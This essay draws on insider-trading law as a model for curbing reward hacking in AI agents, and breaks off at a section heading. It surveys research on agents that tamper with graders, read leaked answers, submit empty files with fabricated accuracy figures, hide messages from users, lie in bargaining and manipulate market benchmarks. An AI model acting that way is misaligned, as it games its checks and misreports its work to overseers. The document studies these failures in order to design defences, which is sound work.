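# Insider-trading rules as a model for AI agents that can influence their own scores

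## The problem and the three insider rules

Corporate insiders are a company's directors, officers and large shareholders. They often learn before the public does about events that will move the share price, and they can cause some of those events or choose when the public hears of them. United States law limits how far insiders may profit from this, and some of the limits apply whatever the insider knew or intended. AI developers face a similar problem, because they judge an agent by a score that a capable agent can often change in ways the developer did not want. Three insider rules look like possible models for handling it: the automatic return of short-term trading profits, periods in which insiders may not trade, and trading plans that insiders fix in advance.

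Suppose an executive at a drug company knows that a trial has failed and also decides when the company will announce it. She sells her shares on Monday and schedules the announcement for Thursday. Monday's buyers pay a price she knows will fall on Thursday. Now suppose an AI agent handles complaints for an online shop. Its developer judges it by its average customer rating, but the agent controls which customers get the survey. It surveys only the ones who thanked it, which raises the average without anyone receiving better service.

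*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Besides writing text on request, as a language model does, an agent can browse the web, use other software and place orders to reach a goal. The agent's *score* is the number people use to judge its work, here the average rating. When the developer also uses the score to train the agent, it is usually called the *reward*.

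Training by reinforcement learning is a matter of trial and selection. In the version that Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, use, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task and a grader gives each attempt a reward. The training program then works out each attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

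The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If four attempts at handling complaints earn ratings of 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 and 4.8, the group's average is 4.2 and the last attempt has an advantage of +0.6. The calculation is the same however the agent got the 4.8. If it surveyed only grateful customers, training makes selective surveying more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) similarly points out that a program that checks only the result cannot distinguish an honest answer from a stolen one, so training makes stealing answers more common.

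### Knowing, influencing and tampering

Reward hacking covers several kinds of conduct, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may know something that its developer meant to keep from it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that a coding agent in training looked up the reference solution in the project's version history, or downloaded the source code from GitHub, instead of solving the task. Such an agent can pass the tests without tampering with them, because it submits working code that it did not write. The developers responded by cutting off the information, for instance by disabling the version-control commands and hiding the history. Superior knowledge is not always a fault, though. Law professors Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques argue in a working paper, reported by the trade publication InGame, that people who obtain information lawfully should be free to use it in prediction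 markets, where traders bet on future events.

In *outcome influence*, by contrast, the agent changes the real event that its score measures. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a trading agent into a simulated stock market and trained it only to make a profit. The agent learned by itself to spoof, which means placing orders and then cancelling them so that other traders misread demand and the price moves. The simulator recorded the price correctly, but the agent had moved it. The complaints agent would do something similar if it gave needless refunds just before the survey, because customers really would be happier.

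In *score tampering*, the agent changes the measurement without changing the thing measured. In the serious form, a model rewrites the process that rewards it. Anthropic, an AI company, compares this to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Selective surveying is a milder case, in which the agent skews the data that go into the average while customers' satisfaction stays the same.

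The two opening examples do not match perfectly, because the executive used knowledge and control over timing, while the agent tampered. Whether this difference ruins the comparison depends on how the insider rules work.

### What each rule forbids or takes away

Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers a public company's directors and officers and anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a class of its shares. If one of them buys and sells the company's shares, in either order, within less than six months, the company can recover the profit. The statute, as quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court, applies "irrespective of any intention". Lawyers call the pair of trades a *short-swing trade* and giving up the profit *disgorgement*. Kaswell points out in *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* that the trading itself remains lawful.

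A *blackout period* is a time when a company forbids its insiders to trade its shares. Companies impose these bans through their own policies, often every quarter. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, note that the bans apply whether or not an executive has inside information, so the company does not have to investigate what she knew before each trade.

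Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, offers insiders a defence. An insider who sets up a *preset trading plan* in good faith before learning any inside information can let the planned trades go ahead after learning it. She gives up the freedom to choose later when to trade. The defence fails if she already had the information when she adopted the plan, as the government alleged of a biotechnology executive in *United States v. Peizer*.

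Ordinary insider-trading cases rest on a different rule with a similar name, Rule 10b-5, a 1942 anti-fraud rule that applies to anyone, insider or not. A prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, which typically means showing that the person knowingly traded on inside information. Honigsberg and Jackson explain that even the elements of the offence are unsettled, because courts have built the law case by case and neither Congress nor the SEC has expressly defined insider trading. According to Kaswell, who wants Congress to repeal or amend Section 16(b), a Rule 10b-5 violation can bring jail, whereas a Section 16(b) violation brings an expensive lawsuit.

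An *automatic rule*, which lawyers call prophylactic, applies whenever stated facts are present, without proof of intent or harm. Section 16(b) and blackout periods are automatic rules. Rule 10b5-1 is only partly automatic, because it also depends on the insider's good faith and what she knew on the day she adopted the plan.

Section 16(b)'s automatic form is the feature that might carry over to AI. Congress wrote the rule mainly to address the misuse of information, although *Convertible Securities and Section 16(b)* adds that Congress also had in mind people whose positions let them manipulate company policy. But because a court takes back the profit without asking what the insider knew, it also takes back profit that came from influence. The rule's simplicity also means that it misses whatever falls outside its stated facts. If the drug-company executive had bought her shares years ago,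 and bought no more within six months of Monday's sale, Section 16(b) would not apply to her.

The three rules restrict her trading, but she can still choose Thursday for the announcement.

### The parallel, and where it strains

In the proposed parallel, the agent corresponds to the insider, its reward to trading profit, and the developer to the company. Insiders can influence events that determine their profit, and agents can influence events or records that determine their reward. A developer following the legal model would leave the agent's abilities as they are and restrict the reward it can collect from using them in specified circumstances.

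| Insider law | AI training |
|---|---|
| Insider: director, officer or large shareholder | The agent |
| The company | The developer |
| Trading profit | Reward |
| Inside information | Knowledge of the answer key, the grader or the timing of the scoring |
| Power over company events and the date of their announcement | Outcome influence |
| Falsifying the company's accounts | Score tampering |
| Disgorgement of short-swing profit | Removing the reward gained under stated conditions, without proof of intent |
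| Blackout period | A period in which the agent may not take certain actions, or in which its results do not count |
| Preset trading plan | A plan the agent commits to before it has information about how its choices would move the score |
| Scienter | Evidence that the agent meant to move its score improperly |

The first problem with the comparison is that an AI agent's job is to influence outcomes. A company hires an executive to run the business, and trading its shares is a separate activity, so lawmakers can restrict her trading without restricting her work. An AI agent has no such separate activity. In Kolt's running example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, so bringing about an outcome is the entire assignment. If a developer took back the reward whenever the agent influenced the outcome, the agent would lose its reward for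 doing its job. Any workable rule therefore has to name particular ways of influencing the outcome. The complaints agent should raise its ratings by solving problems, not by choosing who answers the survey. Giving refunds is a harder case because some customers are owed one.

Reward in training also changes the agent itself, while losing money leaves a person much as she was. A rule that makes an executive forfeit a profit deters her only because she minds the loss. Kolt doubts that incentives of this kind would work on AI agents, since they do not necessarily care about money and a developer who made them care could create the very conflicts of interest that the law tries to prevent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, is more optimistic and argues that competent agents will respond to legal consequences that affect their goals, once they learn of them. Much of this disagreement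 does not apply to training, because a reward alters the weights whether or not the agent values anything. As *How to Count AIs* puts it, training "bakes incentive-responses directly into the model's weights".

That gives the developer a more direct tool than a court has, but one that is awkward to use late. A court can order an executive to repay a profit long after the trade, which puts the money roughly where it would have been. If a developer discovers after the weights have changed that the agent picked its own survey respondents, correcting the number in a log won't repair the damage, because the tendency is already in the model. The developer has to go back to an earlier version or train the behaviour out, so an AI counterpart of disgorgement would work best before the reward reaches the training step.

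### The state of direct proposals

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply Section 16(b), blackout periods or preset trading plans to the training of AI agents, though there may well be an informal forum post on the idea.

Most work on insider trading and AI is about regulating AI in finance, rather than using insider-trading rules as a model for AI agents. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law-school note, treats AI systems as possible insider traders and urges financial institutions to adopt policies for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025) describes a July 2023 draft SEC rule on conflicts of interest in the predictive technology that brokers and investment advisers use. The draft rule aimed at prevention, but it placed duties on firms and did not address how developers reward a model.

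Liu and colleagues tested whether a model would find loopholes in rules during training. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations without their later amendments, including the insider-trading rule 10b5-1 before its reform. They trained a model to score well under the rules without telling it to look for loopholes. On average, it rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. That percentage is rough, because the simulations simplify how institutions work and another language model judged the matches. Still, the result is a fair warning to anyone copying a legal rule into training, because the agent will probe the rule's wording as it works on the task.

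Researchers have drawn on law and economics for AI training before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared specifying what an AI system should do to writing a contract that cannot cover every contingency. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted an economic model of workers with several tasks and proved, under their assumptions, that an optimized agent will neglect any aspect of quality its evaluation leaves out. Kolt observes that duties of loyalty work preventively, by exposing conflicts of interest before anyone exploits them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty, which may partly explain why nobody has tried the more specific insider rules.

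The closest existing work is probably *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*. It sketches a training system with appeals against impossible tasks, confessions by the agent, higher-level judges and random audits. It notes that the result resembles a legal system and invites readers to look for other legal ideas to borrow, but does not list insider rules among them. *RLVP* (2026) describes penalties for actions that a program can verify, separate from the reward for the final result. In its experiments, these penalties cut destructive actions to a sixth of the level under training on results alone. Like Section 16(b), the penalties apply automatically, but they target conduct that the developer considers bad in itself, whereas Section 16(b) removes the profit from trades that remain legal.

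The case for using insider rules in AI training is an argument by analogy that draws on law, economics and machine learning. A developer can study how executives behaved under the rules to learn which details to specify and which evasions to expect. The developer would still need experiments on agents to find out whether they respond as hoped.

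## Finding the ways an agent can move its own score

A rule can't ban particular ways of influencing an outcome unless someone has listed them. The developer's first step is therefore to list every way the agent can affect its score and mark which ones are part of its assigned task. Developers easily overlook the ways that involve influencing people or the grading software.

### Drawing the paths

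A causal influence diagram is a drawing of what an agent can affect, what it knows when it acts and what it tries to maximize. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, build it from nodes and arrows. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is a quantity it tries to maximize, such as its score, and a chance node is anything else that bears on the outcome. A solid arrow from one node to another means that a change in the one can cause a change in the other. A dotted arrow runs into a decision node and means that the agent knows that fact when it chooses. The agent picks a policy π, which gives the probability of each choice in each situation it can observe, to maximize the expected total of its utility nodes:

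V(π) = E[U₁ + U₂ + … | π]

The complaints agent has one utility node, its average rating. Suppose it decides how to handle each complaint, whether to give a refund, who gets the survey and what to write in the case notes. A supervisor reads the notes every month and adjusts the program that calculates the average, for instance by leaving out complaints about the courier. The agent also happens to have permission to edit that program. The solid arrows then form these paths:

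- handling of the complaint → problem solved → customer's satisfaction → survey answers → average rating
- refund → customer's satisfaction → survey answers → average rating
- choice of survey recipients → survey answers → average rating
- case notes → supervisor's adjustments → averaging program → average rating
- the agent's own edits → averaging program → average rating

One dotted arrow runs from the text of the complaint to the decision about how to handle it. Another runs from customers' thank-you messages to the choice of who receives the survey. Without that second arrow, the agent could not single out grateful customers.

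The diagram shows an incentive to influence a node when arrows lead forward from one of the agent's decisions, through that node, to the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Survey answers meet this test, but the shop's courier bill does not. Although the agent can raise the bill by sending every replacement by express, no arrow leads from the bill to the rating. The score therefore gives the agent no reason to raise the bill or to avoid raising it.

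If the developer has a separate program draw the survey recipients at random, the arrow from the agent's choice to the survey answers disappears, and the agent has no incentive to pick grateful customers, however capable it is. An arrow that remains shows only that the score can depend on something. The effect may be too small to matter or too hard for the agent to discover. Everitt and Hutter therefore use the diagram only to rule incentives out, not to establish them. Even this works only if the diagram has the right arrows. If the random draw uses a customer list that the agent maintains, the agent can still shape the survey by deleting names.

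The 2019 paper has a companion test for which facts an agent would benefit from knowing. In its example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system sees the user's step count but not their actual physical activity. Knowing the actual activity would improve its advice, but an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would add nothing, because the system already has the steps. Roughly, a fact is worth observing if it adds to what the agent knows about some part of the score that its decision can still change.

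Applying this test to the complaints agent reveals a path missing from the list above. The random draw closes one path, but if the agent can look up the draw before it handles a complaint, it can put its effort into the customers who will get the survey and neglect the rest.

### Marking the paths that are not the job

The arrows don't distinguish honest work from cheating. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the grading program is another part of the world that the agent may be able to affect. Everitt and colleagues therefore also ask for a set of conditions under which the developer expects the reward to match the intended task. An agent tampers with its reward function when it makes one of those conditions fail. The same approach works for the whole inventory. A developer of the complaints agent might write down that the surveyed customers resemble all customers,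 that they answer freely, that the case notes are complete and that only the supervisor changes the averaging program. Such a list replaces "improper influence" with statements that someone can check.

The 2021 paper divides tampering into two main classes. In one, *reward-function tampering*, the agent changes the program that turns information into a score, or changes that program's output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Editing the averaging program would be the equivalent for the complaints agent.

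Reward-function tampering also includes a less direct form, *feedback tampering*. Developers often train or correct a reward function using people's judgements, so an agent can change the function by influencing those judgements or by keeping them from arriving. A small grid world illustrates both forms. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

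The designers want diamonds, so the intended reward values are a = +1 for diamonds and b = −1 for rocks. The world starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks, and the values become correct if the agent visits a square that represents the user. The agent can also flip the sign of a or b by standing on other squares. In a layout with one diamond and two rocks, an agent that visits the user and delivers only the diamond receives 1 at each time step from then on. If it instead sets both values to +1 and delivers all three objects, it receives 3. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal agent of the standard kind will choose the larger reward. This is a deduction about an ideal agent rather than a measurement of a trained one, but it shows that the set-up creates the incentive even if the agent has no malice.

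The agent in the grid world can also break the conditions by walking around the user, so that the wrong reward function stays in place. The complaints agent could do the same by never escalating the cases that would lead the supervisor to tighten the formula. This would be harder for a developer to notice than an edit to the program, because the only sign in the log would be missing escalations.

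In *input tampering*, the other main class, the agent changes the information the reward function receives but not the function itself. Examples include selective surveying and begging customers for five stars. Everitt and colleagues discuss a harder case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They reason that if this is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, the algorithms are already tampering. Whether it counts as tampering depends on what the developer wanted to measure, because a developer who wanted to make users cheerful would call the same behaviour success. The complaints agent's refunds raise the same difficulty, since a customer with an undeserved refund really is satisfied.

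Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude cases in which an agent earns unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. A developer has to add these to the list. Outcome influence is the most important for the comparison with insiders, and the best-documented example comes from finance.

### A trading agent that loses money on purpose

A financial benchmark is a published number, such as an average price or interest rate, used in other contracts to determine who pays whom. A trader who holds such a contract and also trades in the underlying market can push the benchmark in their favour. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes a series of simulations that Rauterberg conducted with Michael Barr, Megan Shearer, Michael Wellman and others to test whether trading algorithms would learn to do this by themselves.

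An early paper in the series, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, gives the market in detail. Ten ordinary traders and one potential manipulator trade a single security for 10,000 time steps, one unit at a time, through an order book like those of real stock exchanges. At the end, the simulator calculates the benchmark as the average price of all transactions, weighted by volume. Nobody may hold more than 10 units of the security, long or short. The manipulator also has an outside holding of 40 units, positive or negative, whose value depends on the benchmark:

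total gain = gain from trading + (benchmark holding × benchmark)

If the holding is +40, the manipulator gains 40 for every point it adds to the benchmark. Raising the benchmark by 100 points earns 4,000, so the manipulation is profitable as long as the extra trading losses are below 4,000.

In this version the manipulator did not learn but followed a simple hand-written strategy, shifting its price offers by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its holding. It could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, in a market where the security's long-run average value was 100,000. The researchers ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for equilibria, which are combinations where no trader would gain by changing only its own strategy. They repeated this in three kinds of market, which differed in how much the security's value fluctuated and how accurately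 traders could observe it. Each market had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

The manipulator earned less in the market than it would have by trading honestly, but more overall. The ten ordinary traders also gained, because the manipulator kept offering them good prices. The combined gains from trading fell because the distorted prices led some traders to take positions they would not otherwise have wanted. The main losers were people outside the simulated market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contract.

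*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. Rauterberg explains that the team trained two algorithms independently by different methods, one choosing from a fixed menu of actions and the other from a continuous range. The algorithms were rewarded for profit and nobody told them to affect the benchmark, but both learned to trade heavily at a loss to move it.

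A person who deliberately traded like this would plausibly have broken US law on market manipulation. But that law requires intent, and the designers of these algorithms had asked only for profit. Rauterberg argues that this could make the law unworkable for a large class of trading programs. Anyone choosing between intent-based and automatic rules has to address this problem.

The trading losses are the most instructive part for someone drawing up an inventory. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's trades would see a poor trader. The trades make sense once the reviewer knows about the benchmark holding, so the inventory has to include everything that feeds the agent's score, even parts that a different team manages. The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on complaints from people nearby. The ordinary traders were best placed to notice the manipulation, but they profited from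 it, so they had little reason to complain. Customers who receive needless refunds at the shop's expense are in the same position.

The market in these simulations was small and the benchmark simple, and Shearer and colleagues caution that real benchmarks may be easier or harder to move. Later work suggests that noise affects whether an agent discovers manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compared a learning agent with a method that started from the correct form of market model but had to estimate its parameters from data. Neither found the opportunities for manipulation when prices were very volatile. The model-based method did better when volatility was low, and the learning agent did better only at intermediate volatility. An agent may therefore fail to find a way to move its score because the score is noisy,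 and find it later when someone improves the measurement.

An agent can also move a price without trading. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) considers a trading agent that also controls a language model and uses it to post to a feed that other traders read. Any agent that writes to people has a similar way to move its score, by changing what they believe.

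### How often language-model agents use these paths

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step office and programming tasks that had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts. The test recorded every command, and a hidden grader recomputed the answers. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

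The exploits Thaman describes include changing the grading code, reading leaked answers, faking intermediate steps and crashing the grader. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

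Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common. DeepSeek-V3 has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero but did not go through the same reinforcement learning, and it used exploits in only 0.6 percent of runs. All of the two models' later training differed, however, so this comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

Much higher rates appeared when the shortcut lay in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build prediction programs and improve their score on a public test set. The agents could not edit the evaluator. In one task, each row of data came from a source such as a particular device, and the number to predict was

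target = learnable signal + device's own offset + noise

The same devices appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could therefore raise its score by looking up a device's past values instead of learning to predict. The lookup was useless on a hidden test with new devices.

Two language models judged the runs and classed 57.1 percent of them as reward hacking, from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is misleadingly low because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8 percent. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the agents' instructions lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. In hacking runs on which the judges agreed, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88 percent of the time, so ignorance does not explain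 the result.

The judges are a possible weak point, since they came from the same model families as some of the agents. Prasad and colleagues had a model from an unrelated family judge the runs again, and it put the rate at 59.5 percent. They also compared errors on the public and hidden tests. In tasks that asked for a number, the median gap between the two was 1.005 in runs classed as hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the difference confirms that their labels were coherent but doesn't independently prove them right.

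These agents used information that the test had exposed, much as a trader uses a leak, without tampering with anything. A developer who listed only ways to alter the grader would have missed this. Tampering with the grader can also be common. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen in which agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes.

We can learn little about which models are more honest from the gap between 13.9 percent and 76.1 percent, because the studies used different tasks, models and definitions of cheating. Both studies suggest that models cheat more when tasks are harder. In *BAITBENCH* the hacking rate was 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data and 47.9 percent with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues think the larger tables made honest prediction easier. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more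 on harder versions. A developer who tests an agent only on easy cases will probably underestimate how often it cheats.

Some agents also influence the people they work for. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six models sort a user's inbox of 20 messages. The instructions said that messages about a sensitive topic, such as billing complaints, would count against the agent's performance metric. The researchers measured how often each agent kept important messages on that topic from the user, minus how often it kept back other important messages. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the difference ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the instructions forbade it, the difference was still 0.198 for Llama and below 0.06 for the others.

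The agents also had permission, so the 0.72 can't be attributed to the metric alone. Zaman and colleagues varied the stated incentive separately and found that it changed behaviour little on average. They conclude that merely telling an agent how its work will be judged has no real effect. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as they did to permission, while Claude and GPT-5.5 hardly responded to either.

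Incentives had a clearer effect when the researchers built them into the payoff. In a bargaining game, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. If both truly valued the tokens at 10, one that claimed 30 would raise its share from 50 to 75. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for misstating that value. When the penalty was larger than any possible gain from lying, lying fell almost to zero among the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but barely changed for Llama.

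A model's conduct in one task also did not predict its conduct in another. Across five of the tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. A low rate on a published benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a path that the benchmark did not include.

### A path inventory

For each path, a developer needs to know whether anyone can observe the agent using it, whether the task requires it and how soon it affects the score. Observability determines whether a rule can rely on stated facts. Necessity shows where a ban would stop useful work. The delay indicates whether the developer can act before the reward enters training. An inventory for the complaints agent might look like this, assuming that customers answer the survey within a few days:

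| Path to the average rating | Kind | Can the developer observe it? | Does the task need it? | How soon does it reach the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the customer's problem | Outcome influence | Yes, by checking whether the complaint comes back | Yes | Days |
| Giving a refund | Outcome influence | The payment, yes; whether the shop owed it, only on review | Sometimes | Days |
| Choosing who gets the survey | Input tampering | Yes, by comparing recipients with all customers | No | Next survey |
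| Begging for a high rating | Input tampering | Yes, in the message log | No | Days |
| Looking up who will get the survey and favouring them | Use of leaked information | Partly, through file-access records | No | Next survey |
| Slanting case notes or not escalating cases | Feedback tampering | Poorly, because omissions leave little trace | Notes and escalation, yes; slanting, no | A month or more |
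| Editing the averaging program | Reward-function tampering | Yes, if the system records edits | No | At once |

The developer can close some of these paths. For example, the agent doesn't need permission to edit the averaging program, so the developer can withhold it. In Thaman's tests, simple measures of this kind cut exploits by 87.7 percent without reducing the agents' success. Refunds and case notes are harder because the same action can be good service or manipulation, and a rule has to distinguish the two using facts that someone can check.

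The first version of the table will be incomplete. To find missing rows, another team can survey a random sample of customers that the agent cannot identify. If the agent's average rises and the sample's does not, the agent is probably using a path that nobody has listed. Needless refunds raise both averages, so this comparison will not reveal them, and the developer also has to track what they cost.

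## Choosing between proof of intent and an automatic rule

When an agent takes an ambiguous action, such as issuing a refund or writing a case note, the developer can investigate why and respond only if the agent was trying to influence its score. Or the developer can pick a fact that anyone can check and attach a consequence to it every time. Congress faced the same choice in 1934. Early drafts of Section 16(b) barred only the improper use of inside information, but the drafters dropped that version because impropriety was too hard to prove.

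### The errors each approach makes

*Toward a More Efficient Deterrence of Insider Trading* (O'Connor, 1989) compares the two approaches as a general standard and a specific rule. For the complaints agent, a general standard might forbid giving refunds in order to raise its rating. Someone applying it has to find out what the shop owed each customer, what the agent knew about the survey and why it gave the refunds. A specific rule, which a program can apply, might exclude any rating from a customer who received more than $20 without a recorded fault.

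The specific rule leads to predictable mistakes. It throws out the rating of a customer who deserved $30 for a fault that nobody recorded, and it misses an agent that hands out $19 refunds. O'Connor expects a general standard to catch fewer innocent people, because officials can look at the circumstances, but it costs more to apply. People who are unsure where the standard's limit lies also give up legal conduct, so both approaches risk over-deterrence. The specific rule has the advantage of leaving little to argue about, which makes a violator more likely to lose and to settle.

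Courts still face questions of purpose even under Section 16(b). In *Section 16(b) Existentialism*, Strauss describes a conflict between the section's opening clause, which seems to limit it to cases with some risk of speculative abuse, and its operative terms, which impose something close to strict liability. The federal appeals courts disagree about how to reconcile them. A developer should expect similar pressure to consider purpose the first time an automatic rule applies to an obviously innocent case, and should decide beforehand who may grant exceptions.

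### Two readings of Section 16

Most lawyers read Section 16 as a crude rule against trading on inside information. The opening of Section 16(b) supports this reading, since it gives the provision's purpose as "preventing the unfair use of information". In an early appeal, *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation* (1943), the Second Circuit likewise described the evil the statute targeted as speculation by insiders who had an unfair advantage because they did not disclose what they knew.

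In *The Genius of Section 16*, Thel (1991) argues that the section exists to stop managers from manipulating corporate affairs for their own ends and, more broadly, to make public companies run efficiently. He thinks critics who call it an arbitrary insider-trading law misunderstand its purpose. If he is right, Congress was addressing a problem close to outcome influence in AI agents.

Thel argues from the incentives the section creates, its legislative history, the wider history of the period and previously unexplored archival papers. The argument from incentives is fairly easy to check. If an executive must hand over any profit from a purchase and sale within six months, she gains nothing by buying shares, pushing the price up for a few weeks and selling. A companion provision, Section 16(c), forbids insiders to sell their company's shares short, which means selling borrowed shares and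 hoping to buy them back at a lower price. An executive with a short position makes money when the company does badly, so the ban removes a reason to harm it. Even O'Connor, who wants Section 16(b) repealed, would keep the ban on short selling because she thinks insiders are most able to manipulate events when they sell short.

The history is more ambiguous. Kaswell cites a 1965 interview in which Ferdinand Pecora, one of the drafters, remembered Section 16 as "the anti-Wiggin section". Albert Wiggin had sold Chase bank's shares short while he headed the bank, and had taken the profit through private companies. But Wiggin both ran the bank and knew its affairs, so we can't tell from the episode whether his position or his knowledge worried the drafters more. In a single sentence, the report on the Senate hearings condemns insiders for exploiting both their positions of trust and their confidential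 information.

The purpose clause is the main evidence against Thel. Fox (1994), in *Insider Trading Deterrence Versus Managerial Incentives*, calls it unlikely that Congress wrote that clause but had a different primary purpose. This is a good objection to Thel's claim about what Congress chiefly wanted, and the combined evidence seems to favour a weaker version, in which manipulation was one concern among several. A developer borrowing the rule needs only the weaker version, because they care about the rule's effect on incentives, which is the same on either reading.

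In 1987, a task force of the American Bar Association recommended keeping the section, first because it removes officers' temptation to manipulate corporate events. The task force also wanted to remove the temptation to profit from short-term price movements and to penalize the use of inside information, including what it called "softer" information. This meant an insider's better-informed guess about whether a product will succeed or how a negotiation will end. Rule 10b-5 covers trading on such guesses only if the information is important enough to count as material. An AI agent could also have soft information, if it has a sense of what its raters like without ever having seen their instructions. The task force also proposed shortening the section's six-month period to three months.

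O'Connor replies that a 1988 statute made the section unnecessary. Under that statute, an employer that knows of insider trading by its staff, or recklessly disregards the signs, can owe up to $1 million or three times the profit, whichever is greater. She expects companies to respond with restrictions suited to their own risks, such as limited trading periods and advance approval of trades. She would let insiders trade on soft information because their trades help the share price reflect what they believe.

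Companies did adopt blackout periods, but Congress kept Section 16(b). Her preference for tailored rules fits AI training better than securities law, because a developer can choose a different fact for each path in the inventory instead of writing one rule for thousands of companies.

### Why waiting six months might deter anyone

An insider can avoid Section 16(b) by waiting six months before making the second trade, so critics often conclude that it catches only the careless. Fox responds by using portfolio theory to show that waiting has drawbacks for the insider.

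Spreading money over many shares reduces risk because their rises and falls partly cancel out. In the standard theory, an investor looks for the mix of shares with the highest value of

(expected return − return on a safe asset) ÷ standard deviation of the return

where the standard deviation measures how widely the return varies. An officer who hears good news early will buy more of her company's shares than this mix would normally contain. Without Section 16(b), she could sell the extra shares as soon as the news was public. With it, she must either give up the profit or keep an unbalanced portfolio for six months.

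Suppose an officer with inside information buys shares for $200,000, and a week later the news raises their price by 10 percent, a gain of $20,000. If the standard deviation of the share's return is 40 percent a year, it is about 28 percent over the six months she must wait to keep her profit (0.40 × √0.5). On a holding of $220,000, that is roughly $62,000, or three times her gain. An officer who bought without inside information would probably have kept the shares for a long time, so the wait matters little to her. The rule therefore burdens informed trades more than innocent ones, without anyone having to tell them apart.

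This part of the theory does not carry over to AI training. Fox assumes that people dislike risk, but the standard reinforcement-learning agent maximizes its expected reward, so it treats a certain 10 points as equal to an even chance of 0 or 20. The risk created by delaying its reward would therefore not deter it from manipulating its score. A delay could still help by giving the developer time to discover the manipulation.

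The costs Fox identifies apply better to AI agents. Section 16(b) makes officers less willing to own their company's shares or accept share-linked pay, because either can bring an ordinary transaction within six months of another. Fox considers this a real loss because share-linked pay gives managers a reason to increase the company's value. He cites research by Kevin Murphy in which top executives' shareholdings were worth about thirteen times their annual salary and bonus. He also cites a study of 40 companies over five years, in which shareholders' wealth grew by an average of 80 percent where executives' pay depended heavily on share-based awards, and by 27 percent where it depended mainly on bonuses tied to current accounting results. This may overstate the effect of pay, because executives who expect a good few years have more reason to accept shares. Similarly, if the developer discarded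 every rating that followed a refund, the complaints agent would have a poorer training signal and learn less about serving customers who deserved refunds.

Fox does not say whether Congress should keep the section, because the answer depends on how harmful insider trading is and how much share-based pay helps. But he argues that the rule should cover a type of paired trade only if a higher percentage of those trades are based on inside information than of insiders' trades in general. A developer could use the same test. If an audit finds that 10 percent of all refunds are improper, a rule covering refunds in the hour before a survey makes sense only if the percentage in that hour is higher, preferably much higher.

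### The case for repeal and the replies

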